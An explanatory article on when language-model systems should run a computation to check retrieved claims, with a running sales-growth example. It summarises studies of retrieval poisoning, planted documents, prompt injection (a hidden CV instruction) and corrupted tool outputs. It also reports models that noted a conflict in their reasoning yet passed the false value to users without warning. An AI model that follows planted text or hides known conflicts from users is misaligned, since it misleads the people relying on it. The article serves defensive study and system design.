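# When language models should run a computation instead of trusting retrieved text

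## Retrieved claims, computations and the claims a computation can settle

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, and its parameters come to hold a good deal of factual knowledge. Many systems now also give the model text from a search engine or document store while it is answering. That text may be wrong, out of date or planted. A short program can test some of the claims in it in a fraction of a second, but no program can test the others. A developer who wants a model to run code before repeating retrieved claims needs to know which ones a program can test.

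### How retrieved text reaches the model

Apart from its parameters, a model can use only the text in its context window, which has a limited length, when it answers. The background pages of *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) explain that in an ordinary chat, the window holds the system prompt (standing instructions about the model's role), the conversation so far and the latest message. The model keeps no other state between exchanges. Each reply is added to the end of this text and becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

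Retrieval puts more text into the window. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on such systems, describe the standard arrangement in two stages. An encoder E turns the question q and every document D_i in the store into vectors, that is, lists of numbers. A similarity function σ, for instance the cosine of the angle between two vectors, scores how close each document lies to the question, and the retriever R returns the k closest:

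R(q, D) = the k documents with the highest σ(E(q), E(D_i))

The language model F then produces the answer y from the question, those documents and an instruction prompt P:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Neither formula measures whether a document is true. The score σ only compares a document with the question, so a page with the wrong sales figure for the right company scores about as high for "how fast did this company grow?" as a page with the right figure. (Web search engines add signals such as a site's reputation, but these are only loosely related to accuracy.) Poisoning, the planting of false content where a model is likely to retrieve it, exploits this lack of a truth check. In PoisonedRAG, one attack in the survey, each planted passage combines a segment that makes it rank high for similarity with one that steers the answer. Accidental errors, such as typos, can reach the model through the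 same retrieval process.

An invented example will make this concrete. A model is answering a question about a company, and the search brings in a page with the sentence: sales rose from 4.0 to 5.2 million in two years, "24% a year". The two sales figures are inputs, values that a computation starts from. The growth rate is a derived claim, since it follows from the inputs by calculation. Growth at a constant yearly rate g multiplies sales by (1 + g)² over two years, so

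g = (5.2 / 4.0)^(1/2) − 1 = 1.3^(1/2) − 1 ≈ 0.140

or 14.0% a year. At 24% a year, sales of 4.0 million would have reached 4.0 × 1.24² ≈ 6.15 million. Rounding does not rescue the page either: if 4.0 stands for 3.95 and 5.2 for 5.25, the rate still comes to only 15.3%. The derived claim is therefore false if the two inputs are true.

### Tool calls and code interpreters

A language model only outputs tokens, so it cannot search the web or run a calculation as a program by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual solution. The developer specifies the available operations and the form of their arguments. The model outputs a structured request for one of them, known as a tool call. The developer's application or the provider's servers then carry out the operation and put the result, known as the tool return, back into the conversation. The sample call in Anthropic's *Handle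 tool calls* contains the name of a tool, get_weather, and two arguments, the location "San Francisco, CA" and the unit "celsius".

Web search is one such tool. In the smallest example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a developer turns on search and asks for the latest news of the Mars rover. Anthropic's servers run the search and return a response with cited results. The citations let a reader judge retrieval faithfulness, which is how closely an answer follows the retrieved content. A model that repeats "24% a year" and links to the page that states it is perfectly faithful, whether or not the figure is true.

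Another tool is a code interpreter. With OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the model writes Python code and the service runs it in a container that OpenAI describes as a fully sandboxed virtual machine, meaning one isolated from other systems. The program can read files that the user has supplied. If the code fails, the model can rewrite it and try again until it runs to the end, although this doesn't show that the result is correct. For the sales page, the program is one line, `(5.2 / 4.0) ** (1 / 2) - 1`, which gives 0.1402 after rounding. A check is a computation that someone runs to find out whether a claim is true.

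### Why nothing in the text marks it as true

After a model runs a search and uses the interpreter, its context contains the developer's instructions, the user's question, the page's "24% a year" and the interpreter's output, 0.1402, all as tokens. The surrounding format can show which tool a passage came from, but not whether a retrieved page is correct.

Current language models have no firm boundary between text they should obey and text they should only process. David C's post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts them with databases. A developer can write a database query so that the engine never interprets a user's entry as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, and attempts to mark some text as data are added on top of a technology that does not itself distinguish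 data from commands. The post is about prompt injection, where planted text contains a command, such as a hidden line in a CV that tells a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. A false sales figure contains no command, so defences against injection may do nothing about it.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes a model's architecture to supply such a marker for commands. In a conventional model, a token has the same embedding, the vector that represents it at the first layer, wherever it occurs. ASIDE rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, in pairs of coordinates, and leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged. One test measured whether models followed a stray instruction when it was placed among the instructions and ignored it when it was placed in the data. Models with ASIDE scored between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher than conventionally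 fine-tuned versions of the same models. On one set of injection attacks hidden in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%.

That is an improvement, but the rotation encodes a token's role, which somebody has to know beforehand. A designer can settle roles in advance by ruling that external files always count as data. No similar rule works for truth, because no part of the system has information about whether a page is true when it is retrieved, so true and false pages would get the same rotation.

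Training does not supply a marker either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in pretraining have no true or false labels; the model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate their distribution. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. Arbitrary facts that rarely occur in the text, such as the birthday of somebody's pet, follow no pattern. A small company's sales from two years ago are surely the same kind of fact. For such a figure, the model's own answer, which it would give from training alone without retrieved content or tools, is a poor standard for judging the page.

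A model can still use a page's source, its tone and its agreement with other pages to judge whether the text is good. Anthropic relies on this in the document that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. But when a page has been planted, the model's judgement rests largely on text controlled by whoever planted it. Running a check adds something that person did not write, even if the inputs still come from the page.

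### Four kinds of claim

How much a check adds depends on what sort of claim it addresses. Four kinds cover most of what a model retrieves.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 1.24² = 1.5376 | Whether it is true, where a finite calculation decides it |
| Figure derived from stated inputs | Sales grew by 24% a year | Whether the figure follows from the inputs |
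| Fact about an artefact at hand | This file has 10,000 rows | Whether it is true of this copy |
| Fact about the world | A certain minister signed the treaty | Nothing, unless the claim conflicts with other stated facts |

Mathematics is the most favourable case, since the answer depends on nothing outside the program, but a calculation does not always decide a general statement. Suppose a page contains the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. This holds for n = 0 to n = 39 but fails at n = 40, where the value is 1681 = 41². A loop that stops at 39 confirms 40 cases and leaves the general claim open, while checking one more value refutes it. If the claim had been true, no loop could have established it, however long it ran. That would have required a proof, which a program can also verify if somebody writes it in a formal language.

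Recomputing a derived figure can settle whether it is correct only if the inputs are correct. The sales calculation shows that the page's three numbers cannot all be right, given that the period is two years, but it does not show which is wrong. The writer may have miscalculated the rate. Or sales may have started at 3.4 million and somebody mistyped the figure as 4.0, in which case the true rate is 23.7%, the page's "24% a year" is fine, and a model that changes it to 14.0% has introduced an error. A match would not show that the inputs are correct either, because a page with two invented sales figures and a rate of 14.0% could still be consistent.

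A program is better placed than a retrieved page to check a claim about an artefact, because it reads the artefact itself and the page only describes it. If a README file says a dataset has 10,000 rows and a program counts 9,412 in the file, the count is the better evidence, at least for that file. But the file may not be the one the claim is about. Two cases in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), which examines the output of automated research systems, involve this problem. In one, the claim was that a method for solving equations met its boundary conditions exactly, because the relevant terms vanished at the boundary. The retained code contained the factor x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which is zero whenever x or y equals 0 or 1, so the mathematics was correct. But the recorded metrics pointed to different versions of the method file, and nothing adequately tied the completed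 runs to the version that the claim specified. The automated and human assessments both rated the claim "unverifiable".

In the other case, the copies of the source code matched, including their hashes (a hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents), but this did not establish which code and dependencies each run had used. The reviewers concluded only that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether the wrong code had run. A related limit applies to records of every kind. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) states in its table of claims and evidence that proof that a record is intact does not prove that the underlying evidence is true. For example, a matching hash can show that a spreadsheet is the one the company published, but not that the sales in it took place.

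That leaves facts about the world, which a program cannot establish from its inputs alone. *Mechanizing Typed Regulatory Actions for Security Tokens* (2026), a work on software for regulated financial assets, includes a machine-checked result that its program's inputs alone cannot prove external legal or factual truth, because the same input can correspond to different external worlds. The same reasoning applies to any program whose output depends only on its inputs. Suppose the same web page could exist whether or not a minister signed a treaty. The program would receive the same characters and return the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. Adding code would not fix this, because the program needs an input that differs between the two cases, such as a scan of the signature page from an archive. Fetching that scan is another retrieval, and the model must again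 decide whether to trust the source. As the paper cautions, this limit does not make outside testimony false or useless, and for the treaty the sensible course is to find a better source rather than run more code.

Arithmetic can occasionally expose a false claim about the world indirectly. If a page lists the minister's birth year as 1921 and the year he signed as 1919, subtraction shows that something on the page is wrong. But as in the sales example, it only shows that the stated figures conflict and doesn't show which date to discard.

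A sentence often contains more than one kind of claim. In the sales sentence, 4.0 and 5.2 are facts about the world and 24% is a derived figure, so it is better to classify each claim separately than to label the whole sentence checkable or uncheckable. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that works this way. Each item of evidence carries one claim and a pointer to its source. The verifier fetches the source, attempts a mechanical check where the type of evidence allows one, and passes the remaining claims to a separate faithfulness checker. For a claim about the world, that checker can confirm that the source contains the statement, but builders should record this result separately from a successful computation.

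### When a computed verdict is right

A computed verdict on a claim is right when three conditions hold:

1. The inputs are true.
2. The program expresses the claim.
3. The tool return is uncorrupted.

The list adapts one by Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, who divide the sources of tool error into input, context and tool. On their account a tool's output is accurate if the input is accurate, the context is correct and sufficient, and the tool itself works correctly. They write this as

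d(o, o\*) < ε ⇐ d(i, i\*) < ε_i and d(c, c\*) < ε_c and d(t, t\*) < ε_t

where o, i, c and t are the output, input, context and tool, the starred letters are their ideal values, d measures the distance between the two, and each ε is the error that the task can tolerate.

The wording differs because the purposes are different. Sun and colleagues count faulty code from a model as an input error because a code interpreter takes the program as its input. For testing a claim, it helps to keep the figures and the program separate, because a doubtful figure calls for another source, while a doubtful formula needs to be rewritten. Their context condition covers cases such as a robot that has not yet looked inside a closed cupboard. When checking a claim, missing context means either that an input is missing or that the program computes something other than what the claim means.

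It is easy to write a program that runs without errors but calculates the wrong growth rate. Someone who finds the company's sales in three successive annual reports may count three years of growth instead of two and get 9.1%. Someone else may divide the total growth of 30% by two and get 15.0%, which is a simple average, although yearly growth usually means a compound rate. Given the inputs, both programs correctly reject the page's 24%, but the rates they give instead are also wrong.

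A verdict can also be right when an input is false. If sales had started at 4.1 million, the rate would be 12.6%, and "24% is false" would still be correct. Sun and colleagues describe their conditions in words as "if and only if", but their formula is a one-way implication, and this weaker version is the correct one for verdicts on claims. The verdict is guaranteed to be right when all three conditions hold, but it may still be right by luck when one fails.

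Error messages reveal only some failures. Sun and colleagues observe that most errors with deterministic tools, such as code interpreters, come from the input. Malformed input usually triggers an error message, but well-formed input with the wrong content does not, and a fault in the tool itself usually doesn't either. A wrong result returned without an error message is called a silent error, and the calculator in their experiment was designed to produce such errors. In the sales page example, a missing bracket would stop the program and the model could repair it, but a mistyped 4.0 would let the program run and return a precise, possibly false result with no error message.

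## How often models accept wrong content from searches and tools

A silent error misleads the user only if the model passes it on. The model might detect an odd result, calculate the figure another way or report to the user that two numbers differ. In controlled experiments, models often do none of these. How often they fail depends heavily on the tool, the size of the error and where the false content appears in the context.

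### Corrupting three kinds of tool

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive of these experiments in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models a web search, a code executor and an LLM sub-agent (a second language model that does part of a task and reports back to the first), and falsified what these tools returned. The adoption rate measured how often false content that reached the model ended up in its final answer. The override rate measured the same thing, but only on items the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The difference matters because accepting the tool's output may be the best option when a model can't answer correctly on its own, but it is harder to justify when the model can.

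For the search test, the models answered 418 factual questions. Another language model rewrote the search results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text. When the question was who is chancellor of Germany, the false answer was either a plausible one (the former chancellor Olaf Scholz), an invented name (Teslan Fengrave), or the answer to an unrelated question ("11"). The rewriting model also removed the true answer, and it altered the results of any further search in the same way. The tested models therefore couldn't retrieve anything that contradicted the false answer, and could reject it only by using what they already knew.

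The code executor test consisted of 300 problems with a single operation each, such as the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. The model's program ran normally, but the executor then multiplied or divided every number in the output by

r = 1 + p/100

and reversed the sign in half of the problems. For the plausible errors, p lay between 1 and 100 with a median of 10, so r was at most 2. With p = 20, multiplication and no change of sign, the model would read 8.456 instead of 7.047. For the large errors, r ran from about 2 to 101. The factor stayed the same for every run on a given problem, so a model that repeated its program would see the same wrong number again. A model that printed the number 100 would have caught the fault at once, because the executor would have returned 120.

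The sub-agent summarised papers and novels for the model. In the plausible version, one main claim in each summary was false. For example, the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the architecture of today's language models, described a system built on convolution instead of attention. The other version kept the true claims and added a false one.

| Tool | False content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
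|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| LLM sub-agent | Headline claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| LLM sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

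These are averages over models that differ widely. When the code executor returned plausible errors, Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9% of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash 8.3%, and GPT-5.4 nano 60.4%. In search, the rates ranged from 41.1% to 83.4%. Even models that were good at the task often adopted errors. The four GPT models solved 85.2% to 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, yet they adopted the false result on 49.1% to 60.2% of the problems they could solve.

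### Which errors get through

The 35.5% for the code executor probably understates the risk from ordinary mistakes, because half of the false results had the wrong sign. Such errors can be easy to spot, since a logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, for example, cannot be negative. Models adopted 14.7% of the results with the wrong sign, but 56.3% of the false results with the right sign. A mistyped sales figure or a wrong number of years usually doesn't change the sign of a growth rate, so the 56.3% is more relevant for checks.

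Models also adopted plausible errors more often in harder calculations: 13.0% in addition, 42.7% in multiplication, 48.0% in exponentiation and 57.1% in logarithms. They may be comparing the output with their own rough estimates, which are good for sums and poor for logarithms. If so, models are worst at catching tool errors in the calculations where they most need a tool. The growth rate in the sales example involves a square root, which is one of the harder operations.

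In search, adoption rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change fast. Some of this increase is sensible, since a page about a current office-holder is likely to be more up to date than a model whose training ended a year ago. But that does not explain the override rate, which was between 53% and 57% for all three groups of questions. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II when the search results gave that name. Familiarity helped more with the sub-agent, where models adopted 24.0% of the false claims about well-known papers from before their training ended and 55.4% of those about papers published afterwards.

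Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on four stronger models, with 90 questions and plausible false answers.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These override rates are well below the main test's 56.4% average, but the comparison is loose because each model answered each question only once without the tool and once with it. The uncertainty is also large, with a 95% interval of 13.6% to 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate. The extension did not include the code executor, so it does not show how these four models treat a wrong computation.

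### Noticing a conflict and staying silent

A wrong answer does less damage if it comes with a warning. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user that something was wrong. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and without it the share was 1.5%.

Some models that gave no warning about a false result had still mentioned a conflict in their reasoning. Two Qwen models expose their full reasoning, and when they adopted a false result from the code executor, that reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases and contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. The "conflict" label also covered remarks about rounding or formatting, so not every mention was a real objection to the number. The smaller Qwen model gave no warning in any of the 355 runs where it adopted a false result. The GPT models mentioned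 conflicts far less often, but only summaries of their reasoning are available, and these can omit doubts that appeared in the full reasoning.

The final answer is therefore a poor place for developers to look for signs of a problem. Besides detecting conflicts, a system needs a rule for handling them, because without one a model may calculate the right number and still report the wrong one.

### When a search feeds a calculation

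To check a company's growth rate, a model has to find the sales figures and then run the formula. Yang and colleagues built 54 tasks that similarly combine lookup and calculation. In each, the model looked up a literary fact, found the matching value in a table it was given, and did one calculation with that value. Six models did the tasks once with correct tool returns and once with both tools corrupted.

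The models got 98.4% of the answers right when search and the code executor returned correct results, and 19.8% when the results were corrupted. They adopted the false fact in 62.6% of cases and the false calculation in 52.7%. If those two failures were independent, a model would avoid both with a probability of about (1 − 0.626) × (1 − 0.527) ≈ 0.18, close to the observed accuracy. When the fact came from a sub-agent instead of a search, corruption lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 26.2%. The second step therefore did not correct errors from the first, and it added another place where an error could enter.

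Three further tests used longer tasks with a single tool. The override rate was 47.3% on questions that needed several searches and 21.4% on arithmetic word problems, where it ranged from 0.3% to 35.7% across seven models. The rate was highest, at 91.9%, on questions about long documents that a sub-agent had read and the main model had not. This figure is less alarming than it looks, because the questions had four answer options and the models got only 40.3% right without the report, so many of the correct answers they gave up must have been weak guesses. It is reasonable for a model to trust a sub-agent that has read the document over its own guess, and doing so led to 99.2% accuracy when the reports were honest.

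### The same number from a tool, a user and a document

How false content reached the model made little difference for facts but a very large difference for arithmetic. In a comparison, six models received the same plausible errors as a tool result, as information from the user, or under a heading that marked them as context, which resembles standard retrieval. Models adopted false search content 75.4% of the time when it came from the tool, 77.4% when it came from the user and 82.7% when it appeared under the context heading. For the code executor's numbers, the rates were 40.2%, 1.8% and 3.8%, in the same order.

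The models ignored a wrong logarithm placed in the prompt and did the calculation themselves, but they accepted the same number in two out of five cases when a program returned it. They may have done so partly because the prompt for the code executor instructed them to use the tool to solve the problem. As Yang and colleagues note, the conditions also differed in which tools the model had and how the exchange ran, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label.

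Models spotted the wrong arithmetic 96% of the time in this test, but the question itself was a calculation, so the result doesn't show that wrong arithmetic on a web page is harmless. A user who asks how fast a company grew is asking for a fact, and a page with the figure "24% a year" seems to supply it, so nothing prompts the model to calculate. Which of the two sets of numbers applies probably depends on whether the model treats the figure as a fact to look up or a sum to work out, and nobody has yet measured this for derived claims on retrieved pages.

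Models defer to program output, so a check with a wrong formula or a mistyped input could lead a model to abandon a correct figure.

### What reduced adoption

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, and the study tested three. Under "Compare", the model had to check tool results against its own knowledge and the constraints of the task. Under "Verify", it had to respond to a conflict with one more check of a different kind, such as a search from another angle or a different calculation of the result. Under "Disclose", it had to report conflicting evidence to the user.

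| Added instruction | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy with correct results | Code: adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.6% |

The search column slightly overstates the instructions' benefit, because they also changed which questions led the model to false content. On questions where the model met false content both with and without the instruction, Compare lowered adoption by 5.3 points, Verify by 4.0 and Disclose by 2.9. Compare also caused false distrust, where a model rejects correct returns. This mainly affected Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct search results dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. Verify caused little false distrust.

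Verify could help more in a real system than the table suggests. In the experiment, the second search returned the same false answer and the second program ran through the same faulty executor, whereas in practice a second query may well find an accurate page. The effect also varied between models. In the code test, Verify cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3% but had no effect on Gemma 4 31B's.

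Labels on the search results helped a little. When every result was labeled "low reliability" and the prompt told the model to consider the label, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With "high" it was 74.9%. Adoption was about the same for results marked as coming from Wikipedia (72.4%) and from Reddit (72.0%). Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a statistically significant average effect. Using reliability labels in practice also requires knowing which results deserve a low rating.

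Further training on search tasks had mixed results. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same false return and favours the one that does not adopt it. This method lowered adoption in all three models that received it, by at most 4.7 points. Training on examples of successful resistance lowered adoption in one model and raised it in the other two, in one case from 68.8% to 78.6%. The training sets were small (327 pairs for the first method, 258 examples for the second), so these results are weak evidence of what a laboratory could achieve with a larger effort.

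The last intervention used the models' internal activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes text. A simple classifier could tell from them whether a result that the model went on to accept was correct or corrupted. In all three models, it scored at least 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contained information about the errors that did not show in the models' answers. However, the corrupted results included reversed signs and hundredfold errors, which may be easier to detect than a mistyped digit.

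Yang and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction associated with corrupted returns. In Qwen3-30B, a mild push lowered adoption from 58% to 45% on 100 new problems and raised accuracy under corruption from 23% to 29%. A push four times as strong cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct returns fell from 100% to 10%. Rejecting a wrong number helps little if the model has no better one, and the other two models gained little or no accuracy at any positive strength.

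### One false passage among ten

The search test left no true answer for the model to find. Attackers on the open web rarely have that much control, and a model will usually see false pages alongside accurate ones. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such mixtures with Potemkin, software that alters what a model's tools return before the model sees it. The models judged claims from a fact-checking collection using ten retrieved passages, of which one, three or five were false.

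Their measure, the drift rate, is not an adoption rate. It is the share of wrong verdicts among the cases in which the model gave a verdict at all:

drift rate = wrong verdicts / (all verdicts − abstentions)

With no false passages, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong. The figure rose to 40.2% when one passage in ten was false, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. The first false passage therefore raised the error rate more than the next four combined. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, pulls the average up with an error rate of 71.1% at one false passage, and its runs had a high rate of technical errors. The other four models averaged about 34% with one false passage, which is still more than four times the rate with none. All five models date from 2024, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

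Counterintuitively, models reached more wrong verdicts from passages in the neutral tone of a news agency (54.8%) than from formal prose full of citations (42.4%) or hedged rumour (36.9%). The sentence on the invented sales page has this neutral tone. In a separate test, the models wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") and 6.8% when it was confident. Confident wording did not make false claims easier to detect. A model that judges by tone will therefore tend to reject true claims that are cautiously worded and accept false ones that are stated plainly.

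### One false document in a large collection

The attacker in these tests could place text directly among the results, whereas on the web a search first has to find the planted page. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* compares the two situations. The study is undated and recommends the kind of protection that Salesforce sells, so an independent replication would be useful. It tested gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B on questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard puzzles that take several searches to solve. For each of 641 questions, the researchers picked a wrong answer that some model had given and generated a document supporting it.

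When the researchers injected the document directly into the search results, about 80% of the final answers matched the planted answer exactly. Injecting it at the first search or the fifth made little difference. When they instead placed the documents in a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones, where the search engine had to retrieve them, the larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. Less specific documents, each written around a single fact from the question, still succeeded in 18.5% of cases.

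The rate fell from 80% to 22.9% mostly because the model saw planted documents less often in the second setting. If it believed them as readily as in the first, it must have seen one on roughly 29% of the questions (0.229 / 0.80). Neither number measures how often a planted document overrode a correct answer. The larger model could solve only about a fifth of the puzzles even when the collection contained no planted documents, so it usually had no correct answer to abandon.

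Salesforce also found that the models searched less after encountering a planted document and reported more confidence in their answers. They tended to stop looking for an answer and start looking for evidence to support the planted one, and they gave the planted answer even when they found no such evidence. A system that runs a check only when the model reports low confidence would miss these cases.

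### False calculations inside the text

A planted page can also claim that somebody has already checked its answer. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how models lose track in long conversations, contains the closest test of this. One experiment adds a wrong answer, usually the right one plus 1, to each of 103 school mathematics problems and presents it as an "important hint from a previous verified calculation". Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of the problems without the hint and 63.1% with it, although it had the complete problem both times.

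A second version placed the wrong answer in an earlier turn of the conversation, as if the model had already solved the problem, and accuracy fell to 33.0%. Lin and colleagues caution against comparing the results from the two versions because the wording and position both differ. Special training on conversations brought accuracy back to 88.3% with the hint and 89.3% with the false earlier solution, so training can reduce this weakness in a model of this size.

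The result is at most suggestive for retrieved content. The hint was part of the user's message, which a model has more reason to trust than a web page, and it included an instruction to use the value if it was at all consistent with the problem. The experiment also tested only one small model. But an attacker can easily add the words "verified calculation" to a page, and the experiment gives no reason to treat them as evidence.

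Larger models seem to cope better with wrong arithmetic in their context. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution and let them finish it. Some beginnings contained one wrong equation, such as 9 × 4 = 15. These errors lowered the smallest models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, and the loss shrank strongly as models grew. Larger size helped less with changes of unit. A beginning that switched from minutes to seconds, without any error, still lowered mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%. A model could make the same mistake when it copies inputs into a program from reports that give one year's sales in thousands and the next in millions.

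### Why a faithful answer repeats a false page

Developers who want to know whether a retrieval system works often measure retrieval faithfulness. The usual procedure splits an answer into separate claims, and a person or a second language model decides for each claim whether the retrieved text supports it:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

The answer "sales rose from 4.0 to 5.2 million in two years, or 24% a year" makes three claims: the starting figure, the final figure and the rate. The page supports all three, so the answer scores 3/3 = 1, even though the rate is wrong. A model that checks the calculation and writes the correct rate, 14.0% a year, scores only 2/3, or 0.67, unless the scorer also accepts calculations from the page's figures as support.

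The measure is designed to catch invented content, and it rightly gives a low score to a model that makes up a sales figure found on no page. But training or selecting models for a high score also rewards them for following the retrieved text, which helps when the pages are accurate and produces wrong answers when they aren't. Zhan and colleagues call this the grounding paradox, because relying on outside sources reduces invention but also makes the model easier to manipulate.

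In the overreliance study's prompt experiment, the six models answered 94.2% of the questions correctly when given correct search results, but repeated the falsehood 75.4% of the time when given plausible false ones. A test containing only correct pages would have missed the second result. To find out whether a system checks what it retrieves, a developer has to include pages known to be wrong and score the answers for truth separately from their faithfulness to the pages.

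### What more sources can do

The traditional defence against a bad source is to consult others. Suppose a system retrieves n pages that each state a value, m of them give the same false value and the rest give the true one. A rule that picks the most common value is right exactly when

m < n/2

More pages help if each one is more likely to be right than wrong. If each page is false with probability q, independently of the others, and all false pages agree, the chance that the majority is right changes with the number of pages as follows.

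| Chance that a page is false | 1 page | 5 pages | 11 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 40% | 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 60% | 40% | 32% | 25% |

In the last row, each additional page makes the result worse. The effect depends on the share of wrong pages among those retrieved, which can be far higher than their share of the web or the document store. The specific documents in the Salesforce experiment made up less than 1% of the collection, but they were written to match the questions. An attacker who plants six pages that closely match one question can take up most of the top ten results.

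The independence of retrieved pages is just as doubtful when nobody is attacking the system. Ten news sites that print "24% a year" may all have copied it from one press release, in which case counting them as ten votes adds no evidence. Voting works better if the system first groups pages by where they got the figure, but pages often don't cite a source.

Language models do not reliably follow the majority of the passages they are given. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, one passage in ten was false, and the models were wrong 40.2% of the time. A strict majority rule would have rejected the false passage if the other nine addressed the claim, but some of them may have been irrelevant, leaving the false passage with a larger share of the relevant evidence. A developer who wants a majority rule therefore has to write it into the software around the model.

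A model can check a derived claim by calculating it, without counting the pages that repeat it. The inputs from the sales page give a yearly growth rate of 14.0%, however many pages say 24%, so an attacker gains nothing by planting more copies of the wrong rate. The inputs still need corroboration, but that is a smaller question, and the model can often check them against the company's annual report, where the figures originate. Two matching inputs from the report are stronger evidence than any number of pages that agree on the growth rate.

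## Deciding when to run a check and making sure it runs

Recalculating one growth rate takes a line of code, but answering a research question can involve retrieving dozens of pages with hundreds of figures. A system that checks every figure runs slower, costs more and sometimes rejects correct ones. A developer therefore has to decide which claims to check. The system then needs a way to start those checks, because a model often doesn't run them on its own.

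### A rule for when a check pays

Suppose a system is about to act on a retrieved claim. It should run the check first when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the claim is false | 0.05 |
| d | Chance that the check catches the claim if it is false | 0.9 |
| L | Loss from acting on the false claim | $200 |
| c | Cost of running the check | $0.02 |
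| f | Rate of false distrust: the chance that the check rejects the claim if it is true | 0.03 |
| M | Loss from rejecting a true claim | $50 |

The rule compares two expected losses. Without a check, the system accepts the claim and loses p·L on average. With one, it pays c, still loses L when the claim is false and the check misses it, and loses M when the check rejects a true claim. Checking is cheaper if

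p·L > c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·M

and subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both sides gives the rule.

With the invented values, the left side is 0.05 × 0.9 × $200 = $9.00 and the right side is $0.02 + 0.95 × 0.03 × $50, or about $1.45. The check saves roughly $7.55 per claim. Solving for the p at which both sides are equal gives the break-even point:

p\* = (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M) = 1.52 / 181.50 ≈ 0.0084

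So the check pays as soon as more than about 0.8% of such claims are false, or one in 120.

Nearly all of the $1.45 comes from false distrust, and only two cents from running the program. If the check never rejected a true claim, the break-even point would fall to about 0.01%. Developers will usually gain more by making the check reject fewer true claims than by making it faster. They can also lower M, for instance by having the system look for a second source after a failed check instead of dropping the claim. The break-even point depends just as much on the stakes. If acting on a wrong growth rate cost only $5 and the other values stayed the same, the left side would shrink to $0.23 and the check would be worth running only if more than a quarter of the claims were false.

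The symbols d and f are easy to get wrong. The chance d has to cover every step up to the final answer, because a program that prints 14.0% has caught nothing if the model still reports 24%, as the overreliance experiments suggest it may. Published figures for the rate f are hard to find. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) reports 3.2% for two Claude models that had to review their own solutions to mathematical problems. Each model wrongly flagged one of 31 correct tool returns, so the 95% interval for each runs from about 0.1% to 17%. In the worked example, even 17% would raise the right side only to $8.10, still less than $9.00.

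### When an adversary chooses the claims

A developer can estimate p by counting past errors. If 50 of 1,000 growth rates tested from company news pages were wrong, the developer can use 5% for the next one, provided it was produced in the same way. Typing and arithmetic errors recur at fairly steady rates, but planted claims don't, because the person who plants them can react to the system.

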